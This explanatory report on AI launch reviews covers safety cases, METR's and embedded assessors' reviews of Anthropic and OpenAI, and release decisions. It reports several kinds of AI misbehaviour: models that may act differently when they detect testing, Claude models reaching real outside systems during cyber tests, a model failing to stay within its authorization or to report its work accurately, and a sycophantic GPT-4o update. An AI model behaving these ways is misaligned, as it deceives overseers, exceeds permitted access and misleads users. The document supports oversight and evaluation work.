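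OpenAI has recently turned to safety cases for training runs and research agents, where the method is still more a goal than a finished technique. The benefits office can count errors, but a developer has to argue that a model has no undiscovered dangerous tendencies, and the model may change during the run.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behavior and is still unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support this one: two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

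Weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if the pieces don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, all four miss it less than 1% of the time. If one cause can make them all fail, such as the model detecting that it is being tested, the chance that all four miss it stays near 30%. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with possible sudden changes in capabilities as models grow. Reviewers of any safety case should look for such common causes first.

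### Why good results can mislead

Small choices in a test's design can change its result. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarizes advice Anthropic gave in November 2026. Scores can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis. A single-message test misses failures that occur when people lead a model toward harmful information step by step, since a model that answers the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that limited use by its own staff had revealed failures its tests had missed.

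A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities only because the testers made a weak attempt to draw them out. Suppose a model can break into a practice server in one attempt out of 20. Testers who give it one try will probably record a failure, while an attacker who gives it 50 tries has about a 92% chance of at least one success. Better tools and longer time limits can also raise the score. Testers should therefore record in the file how much effort they made, and that effort should match what a determined user could put in.

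Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its underlying abilities, which makes the test riskier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The testers were wrong about the test conditions and couldn't have learned this from the scores. According to Ryan, Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped many of the tests that give models internet access.

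Testing works because a model's behavior in the sample resembles its behavior elsewhere. But if a model can tell that it is being tested, and acts differently when it can, then even a thousand clean results show only how it behaves in tests, and adding more test cases does not solve the problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. Reviewers can ask for records of ordinary use, or for the model's reasoning during the tests, which may show whether it suspected it was being tested.

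The results may also come from an earlier version of the system. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report. The report and the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview, as METR's reviewers stated. In an ordinary company, people often copy a score from one slide deck to the next without the version number, so every result in the file needs the version and date beside it.

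### Internal validators and outside testers

The people who built a system chose its tests, so they are badly placed to notice what the tests leave out. For regular assessments, NIST calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. It also advises organizations to check that these people have enough independence, standing and resources. A validator who only reads the team's report can catch errors in the reasoning but not in the data. It is better to let the validator rerun some tests and design at least one the team has not seen.

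Internal validators know the system and can start early, but they share an employer with the team. Outsiders have more freedom to disagree but usually see less. An organization can use both and show the work of one to the other. Anthropic did so in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from the company's deployed models, and Anthropic published it with an internal review and a separate review by METR. For a later report, on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version left out, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

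Most organizations cannot call on METR and would benefit from a more standardized form of outside review. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) proposes one, using accounting's distinction between audit and assurance. An audit mainly checks results after deployment and looks for violations, while assurance also examines how people built the system, can begin during development, and aims to improve it. The assessors interview everyone involved, from leaders to the people the system affects, and rate the work against a rubric of good practice.

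The researchers tried this method on a tool that tags documents at a large private firm and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and found problems specific to each. They also interviewed six experts about the method. Two trials, both run by the method's designers, are limited evidence, and the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that a better process causes better outcomes. But an interview can reveal things a test can't, such as that nobody asked the housing caseworkers what they needed.

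Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can reveal problems before the reviewer reads any of it. Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that this search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

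### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), about the company's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's feedback but none of their conclusions.

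The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Unlike Anthropic, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

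For an approver, the reason a risk is low matters almost as much as the risk itself. Safeguards that keep the risk low may also make the next model safe, as long as they still work on it. But if the risk is low because the model is too weak to do great harm, that argument no longer holds once a stronger model arrives, and Anthropic releases stronger models every few months. If an approver records only that the risk is low, later reviewers can't tell from the record which reason applied.

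METR had much deeper access for its next reviews of Anthropic, which concerned the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered the models that existed on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

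Deeper access came with more redaction. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The October review was fairly shallow but readers could see all of it, while the November review was deep but readers could see only part. Outsiders who want to check the reasoning themselves will prefer the October review, but an approver inside the company, who can read everything, gets more from the November one.

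### The dispute over embedded assessors at OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a frontier model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch the dangers of internal use, and too narrow because many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. In an earlier pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whole companies. This gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. An embedded assessor goes further by working inside the developer for weeks or months.

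The investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed the limits of a short visit. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

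In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes the internal workings of models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The newsletter thezvi quotes the scope of each assessment, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of Transluce's assessment.

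| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may question |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, still needs agreement on its scope |
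| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks; may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx also said that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers. According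 to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, which could make other employees wary of talking to assessors.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official confirmation of what they learn informally. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only with that confirmation or independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

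The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, is too dismissive of the assessments' value. It objects that OpenAI can approve members of the assessors' teams, but any company would screen visitors who will handle unreleased models. OpenAI's power to choose which employees the assessors question is harder to defend, since it may leave out the people who know about a failure.

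Transluce negotiated several terms that other assessors could copy. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, including the findings on internal models that the public won't see, and Transluce can take complaints to the committee directly. This should be valuable to the committee, which has no known staff of its own.

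Goodfire's position is less independent. Its assignment looks much like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Debugging a developer's training runs is useful, but a launch review shouldn't count it as an outside opinion.

thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could find that the alignment tests are excellent without learning whether anyone delayed a launch because of them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin on that question in early 2027, with a second assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

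## Hold the review, record the decision and release in steps

A launch review has six steps. The team closes the file, reviewers comment in writing, someone presents the case against launch, reviewers ask questions, the approver decides, and someone records the decision. For a high-risk system, this might take a week, including an hour or two in a meeting.

Google and NASA have both described how they review launches. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a full-time team of launch reviewers that the company set up in 2004. About five engineers reviewed more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years, or roughly two a week each. They mostly checked whether a service would keep running under load. Reviewers of an AI system also have to consider whether it should run at all, but the process is similar.

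Closing the file about five working days before the meeting means everyone judges the same evidence. Otherwise the team may bring a new, favorable result that nobody has had time to check. If late evidence matters, the chair can postpone the meeting.

A standard list of questions also keeps reviews consistent. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, credits Google's common checklist with making its review results reproducible. Such lists tend to grow, so Google once required a vice president to approve every new question. Later, reviewers had to justify each one, ideally by pointing to a past launch disaster. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, includes a question about what happens when a machine fails. An AI team might ask what happens when its supplier changes or withdraws the model.

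Even experienced organizations neglect this preparation. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), parts of the agency did not properly document their independent project reviews and completed key steps late or not at all.

Reviewers then send the chair written comments before they see each other's. Each gives a provisional view, a rating of the main risks, and the evidence that would change the view. The chair can then start the discussion with the disagreements. In open discussion, people tend to follow the first or most senior speaker, and the chair may never learn that two of them rated the same risk differently. SpaceNews reported one such difference over stuck valves on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. Boeing thought the risk was low and NASA thought it was moderate, and the difference came out in a flight readiness review, the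 meeting where NASA decides whether a mission is ready to launch.

Someone from outside the team speaks first at the meeting and presents the strongest case against launch, so that the team's enthusiasm doesn't set the tone. Colleagues may dismiss an assigned critic as playing a part, so the chair should also ask who really disagrees. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* tells managers to seek out dissent because in some of the agency's accidents, including Challenger in 1986, sound objections never reached the people deciding.

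The team answers questions from the file. Needing new evidence for an answer is a reason to postpone the decision, since nobody in the room can check that evidence. The team then leaves so that reviewers don't have to criticize colleagues' work in front of them.

The chair asks each reviewer for a final view, starting with the most junior, and the approver states the decision in one sentence. Otherwise, the meeting can end with "let's go ahead and keep an eye on it", which the team takes as a go and a worried reviewer as a conditional approval. Someone writes the record before people leave, because reviewers will remember their doubts differently once they know how the launch went.

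In a company of ten, two people can do all this, one to write the case against launch and one to decide. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a light ethical review into the ordinary planning meetings of small medical AI firms. The proposal had not yet been tried on a product when the paper was published.

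### How NASA records dissent

In June 2006 NASA held a flight readiness review for the space shuttle Discovery. Its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no go". They feared that 37 small foam ramps on the fuel tank could shed debris and damage the shuttle, as a larger piece of foam had done to Columbia in 2003. Most managers wanted to fly and fix the ramps later. Many were wary of making a second major change to the tank before test-flying the first.

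O'Connor and Scolese signed the launch certificate, but both crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. They wrote their reasons beside their signatures. Both considered the risk of losing the shuttle unacceptable, but neither appealed because they accepted the risk to the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue flight came. O'Connor said he voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to NASA's administrator, who approved the launch.

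A vote count would have left out most of this. The administrator learned from the written notes which risk he was accepting and what made it tolerable. Discovery's safe return doesn't show that the two men were wrong, because the shuttle would probably have returned even if the chance of losing it had been one in 50.

NASA also has a procedure for pursuing an objection after a decision, and it forbids retribution against people who use it. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that anyone can use the procedure, regardless of seniority, if they have a clear rationale and believe the decision is bad enough for the agency to need a higher-level review. The two sides first agree on what they disagree about. Each then sets out the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal through a chain of technical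 officials, separate from the project's own management, as far as the administrator.

Ordinary preferences do not qualify as dissenting opinions. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier guide, gives "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" as an example of such a preference.

A formal route for dissent also helps managers who want to get on with the work. Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disputes that continue after a decision because nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution, or that delay a decision because somebody keeps threatening to file one. A release board can prevent both by giving reviewers a fixed time, such as two working days, to appeal to a named executive.

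### Go, conditional approval, hold and no-go

The approver needs four possible decisions, each of which tells the team what it may do next.

| Decision | What the approver has concluded | What the team may do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The system meets every condition, and its benefits justify the remaining risk | Launch as proposed |
| Conditional approval | The system is acceptable within limits, or once the team has done certain things | Launch within those limits, or after doing those things |
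| Hold | The evidence is too incomplete for a decision | Collect the missing evidence and return on a set date |
| No-go | The evidence is sufficient, and the system is not acceptable in its present form | Change the system and apply again, or stop |

A hold here means only that evidence is missing, which is narrower than Cooper's use of the word. NASA called this kind of hold in 2024 while deciding whether two astronauts should return from the space station in a Starliner whose thrusters had malfunctioned. One participant recalled in The Space Review that most people said they needed to do more work when officials asked whether they had all the data for a good decision. Officials asked this first, so nobody had to defend a position before the data was in. NASA later decided unanimously to bring the spacecraft back empty.

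That was probably the right decision, but unanimity is weak evidence that everyone was heard. According to Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut*, NASA's own February 2026 report found that staff felt overwhelmed by frequent meetings during the incident, and that people outside Boeing and the responsible NASA program felt particularly excluded. An organization that copies NASA's forms should also hold few meetings and check who is missing from them.

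OpenAI's September 2026 decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a no-go because the tests were conclusive, although the company spoke of holding the model back. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

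OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber under something close to a conditional approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model on November 5. OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws and rated it Critical under its Preparedness Framework. The company therefore gave access only to selected customers who do authorized security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

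Many approval conditions fail because they are too vague for anyone to show that they were broken, such as "The team will monitor accuracy closely." An enforceable condition has an owner, a test, an expiry date and a consequence. The owner is one person, preferably someone who doesn't gain from the launch. The test produces a result that two people would read the same way. The approval ends on the expiry date unless somebody renews it, so the system stops if everyone forgets about the condition. The consequence is an action agreed in advance, with someone assigned to take it if the condition isn't met, so nobody has to call a meeting first.

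Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the production readiness review that the company's site reliability engineers hold before they take over the running of a service. One to three engineers examine the service, rank the improvements it needs, and agree on a plan with its developers. They accept responsibility for the service only after enough of that work is finished. The developers want to hand the service over, so they have a reason to do the work. The drawback is that taking on each service typically took two or three quarters.

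### The benefits office decides

The hypothetical benefits office holds its review on March 10. The team has announced that the system will start on April 1. The team has tested 1,500 of the 2,200 cases in its plan and found two serious errors. It points out that the plan allows two.

However, the plan allows two errors in 2,200 cases. With two errors in 1,500 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.42%, above the 0.3% limit. If the board accepted this result, a system with a true error rate of 0.3% would have about a 17% chance of passing, compared with 4% under the full plan.

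The board therefore holds the launch and sets a second meeting for March 24. Checking the other 700 cases will take about 230 hours, or six working days for six caseworkers. The cases must come from the random sample the office drew at the start. The team may not change the system in the meantime, because the results would then cover two different versions. To pass, the system must handle all 700 cases without a serious error. A system with a true serious-error rate of 0.1% has about an even chance of passing.

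The system makes a third error in 2,200 cases, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 0.35%, above the limit, so it fails. The team asks to extend the test to 4,000 cases, since the plan for that size allows six errors. The board refuses because letting a team extend a failed test gives it two chances to pass. A system with an error rate at the limit would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 4%. The team can still find the cause of the errors, fix the system and use one of its retests.

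One member suggests using the system only where a caseworker fully checks every draft. The plan already had caseworkers check and sign the letters, but the 0.3% limit counts errors before correction, so their check doesn't help the system meet it. Under the proposal, a caseworker would read the claim and note down a decision before opening the draft. This would take 35 minutes per claim, compared with 20 for the ordinary check and an hour to write the letter by hand. On 3,000 claims, it would still save 1,250 hours compared with writing by hand.

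The board could easily use such a proposal to get around a condition that the system has just failed. If every failed system got restricted use, the limits would soon have no effect. But the team's safety case already included a separate claim that at most 100 letters in 50,000, or 0.2%, would go out with a serious error, so the figure wasn't invented to save the launch date. The office's director, who isn't on the team, agrees to make it the condition for restricted use.

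The board then asks for evidence that caseworkers catch errors. The best evidence is the earlier trial, in which caseworkers caught 70 of the 100 drafts planted with errors. Allowing for chance, the true catch rate is probably above 60%. If the system makes serious errors in 0.35% of drafts and caseworkers miss 40% of them, about 0.14% of letters will go out with serious errors, which is within the new limit. Caseworkers' signatures don't show that they catch errors, because people can sign letters they have barely read. A low number of complaints doesn't show it either, since a claimant who wrongly gets a refusal may never find out.

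But the caseworkers knew about that trial, so the board decides that the evidence is good enough for 3,000 drafts and too weak for 50,000. It writes this record:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Claims drafter, version 1.4, with the instructions and permissions listed in the review file |
| Proposal | Draft all decisions from April 1 |
| Evidence | Three serious errors in 2,200 cases. Upper bound 0.35%, limit 0.3%. The system met the conditions on legal reasons and on returning to the old process. Caseworkers caught 70 of 100 planted errors. |
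| Decision | No-go for the proposal. Conditional approval for one group of caseworkers to use up to 3,000 drafts from April 6, with a full check of each. No winter heating claims. |
| Condition 1 | Caseworkers keep catching errors. Owner: head of claims quality. Test: 30 planted drafts a month. If caseworkers catch fewer than 15, the owner switches the system off that day. |
| Condition 2 | Drafts stay accurate. Owner: head of claims quality. Test: serious errors that caseworkers find in real drafts. At the sixth, the owner switches the system off. |
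| Expiry | After 3,000 drafts or on July 17, whichever comes first. Unless the board renews the approval, caseworkers go back to writing every letter. |
| Residual risk | Probably one or two wrong letters in 3,000; about four if both rates are as bad as the tests allow. The director accepts this. |
| Dissent | Head of appeals: caseworkers will be checking less carefully by June. Wait for a second trial that they don't know about. |
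| Sign-off | Chair of the release board, March 24 |

Both thresholds come from calculations. One month's planted drafts would detect a fall in the catch rate to 40% about 82% of the time, and would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time if the rate stayed at 70%. For the second condition, caseworkers who catch 70% of errors would find about two in 3,000 drafts from a system with a 0.1% error rate, and about seven if the error rate was 0.35%. Stopping at the sixth error would halt the worse system about three times in four and the better one about 2% of the time. A low count could also mean that caseworkers have stopped looking, and only the planted drafts can show whether they have.

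NIST advises organizations to mark which residual risks they have accepted, transferred or barely reduced, and to tell users about the system's known limitations. The caseworkers should therefore see the three errors from the test. The dissent is also useful because it contains a prediction the office can check in June.

### How to widen a release

The 3,000 drafts are the first step of a staged release, in which the office gives the system to a growing share of users and decides again before each increase. By the same arithmetic as in the sampling plan, about 3,000 cases give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. After only 1,000 cases, there is still a 37% chance that the failure has not appeared. These figures assume that staff notice every such failure. If they notice 70%, the first stage needs about 4,300 cases for the same 95%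 chance.

The size of the first group determines how long it takes to collect 3,000 cases. Google usually releases a new feature to between 1% and 10% of users first. Its satellite image service handles several thousand requests a second, so 1% of them would supply 3,000 cases in under two minutes. The benefits office handles only 200 claims a day. Using a tenth of them would take 150 working days, or about seven months. Using all of them would take 15 working days but would expose every claimant to the system. The board chose a quarter of the claims because that takes 60 working days.

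Each stage also has to last long enough for slow-emerging problems to show up. If claimants have 30 days to appeal, the office won't learn about the last wrong refusals until a month after the letters go out, so it should wait that long before expanding. The people in each stage should also resemble those who will be added next. The office can't use three months of spring claims to judge how the system will handle winter heating support, so it needs a separate test before it adds those claims.

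An organization can collect some of this evidence before anyone relies on the system. Engineers can send a copy of real requests to the new service and discard its answers, which Google calls a "dark launch". This resembles the silent evaluation at Duke, and the office could do the same with live claims while caseworkers write the letters themselves.

Google decides in advance how long to observe each stage. Engineers may install new software on a few machines in one datacenter, then on all the machines there, and then worldwide, observing it after each step. If the software crashes or misbehaves during an observation period, Google's tools automatically restore the old version without waiting for people to agree. But an AI system can fail without crashing. Monitoring software would not flag a well-written letter that refuses a valid claim, so the office also needs people to check for signals.

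More people should be able to stop the system than to restart it. Any caseworker in the first group can suspend the use of drafts for the day by telling the head of claims quality, who can switch the system off for everyone. Only the board can turn it back on.

Switching a system off does not undo what it has already done. Google can restore the old version of a website in minutes, but a benefits office has to find everyone who received a wrong letter, so it should keep a list of the claims the system handled. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so its last chance to refuse is before the first release.

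On April 7, 2026, Anthropic limited the preview of its Mythos model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Tying the next stage to safeguards instead of a date was sensible. On May 28, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on the safeguards and would release models of similar ability within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

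The public version, Fable 5, came out on June 9. Three days later the US government acted to restrict it over a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that affected cybersecurity. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after the problem was addressed, and that Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. Trusted organizations had kept using Mythos, which the newsletter describes as the same model without the safeguards.

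Anthropic could learn a lot about what the model could do from nine weeks with trusted users, but little about whether the safeguards would hold, because those users had a version without the safeguards and no reason to attack them. Anthropic may well have tested the safeguards in other ways, but the general public was still a new kind of user. A developer in that position could treat the public release as a new first stage, for example by limiting the number of new accounts each day and inviting skilled testers to attack the safeguards before raising the limit.

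## Keep reviews from being skipped, rushed or overruled

A carefully designed launch review can still fail if people skip it, rush it, or overrule it because the numbers look good. It can also fail if the people who object have to prove that a system is dangerous. Most of the documented AI cases involve OpenAI. This doesn't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, since few other developers have had former executives and directors answer questions about their reviews under oath.

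### Microsoft's test in India

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, witnesses described two disputes over the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. The disputes concerned different models and happened about a year apart, but some press accounts conflate them.

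The earlier dispute was about GPT-4, which Microsoft tested on Bing users in India in late 2022, before OpenAI had released the model and without the board's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, told the court about the test. Campbell did not think the model itself was a huge risk, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low. When The New York Times asked about the test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4 and then confirmed it.

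According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the India test from an employee, not from Altman. The employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. In the same account, Altman told the directors that winter that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one.

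The safety board could review only what somebody submitted, so its own files would not have revealed the test. Someone at OpenAI could have found it by checking a list of the models that people outside the companies could use against a list of the models the board had approved, and repeating the check every week. The check has to include partners, because a partner that runs its own copy of a model can release it without asking. A contract can require the partner to report every test on outside users and to give an approval number before the test starts.

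### The claim about GPT-4 Turbo

The later dispute took place in 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that Murati then made sure the board reviewed the model, to be safe. She testified that Altman had not told her the truth.

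Tasha McCauley, another former director, described the same claim in her deposition and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes a Business Insider passage that reports this correctly. But a reposted version of the article, Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, places the launch of GPT-4 Turbo "in India", a detail from the other dispute. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's testimony contradicts him. Microsoft skipped a review in 2022, but when somebody proposed skipping one in 2023, Murati prevented it.

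Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about "misunderstandings" with them, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He did not address what he told Murati about the lawyers in either answer. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined only in August 2024, after both disputes.

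On May 18 the jury deliberated for under two hours and found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, so the court did not decide whether anyone had evaded a safety review. Musk said he would appeal.

Murati's testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company. But she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her account of checking with Kwon is also specific, and Kwon could have contradicted it.

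The warning sign in this case was that the exemption came secondhand, from an executive with an interest in the launch. Murati asked the lawyer directly, but a less senior employee might not have dared to check the chief executive's claim. A written rule that only the release board can grant exemptions, and only in writing, would make that check routine. Lawyers can advise on whether the law requires a review, but the board should decide whether the company's own rules require one, including in borderline cases such as whether a faster version of an approved model counts as new.

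It is also unclear how much protection the safety board's reviews gave in those years. Toner said in her deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

### Testing in days instead of months

OpenAI tested GPT-4o only briefly before releasing it on May 13, 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the preparedness team's tests into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One employee said that OpenAI had "basically failed at the process." The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days and reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened on May 14. According to the Journal's sources, an analysis finished after the release found that the model exceeded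 an internal standard for persuasiveness.

OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the tests had been adequate but that the team did not want to work that way again. The safety report that OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasiveness as a medium risk, and OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating. So the late finding would not necessarily have stopped the launch, but the problem is that the people who approved the launch did not have it.

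The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some testers of o3, which was released that month, had less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. METR wrote that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance.

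OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The answer is fair for known dangers, because a computer can run last year's 5,000 test questions overnight. Unknown dangers take longer to find, because somebody has to explore the model and follow up on whatever looks odd. Suppose testers find half of a model's remaining unexpected flaws every four weeks. They would find about 16% in one week and about 98% in 24 weeks.

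Outside access has improved since then. Some of the embedded assessors who began work at OpenAI in late 2026 have months there, and the company's reviews now start before release. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although launching would have been easier commercially. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a minimum testing period, so another rushed launch could still comply with its rules.

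A review is rushed when the model arrives late but the launch date stays fixed. If testing was due to take 20 working days and the model arrives eight days late, the testers have only 12. Fixing the number of testing days instead of the launch date prevents this, because the launch then moves back by the same eight days. The review file should also state how long each group of testers had, so that an approver can see, for example, that a clean result came from only four days of testing and weigh it accordingly.

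### When good numbers outvote the testers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the old version on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of how the launch decision went wrong.

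The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users often reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

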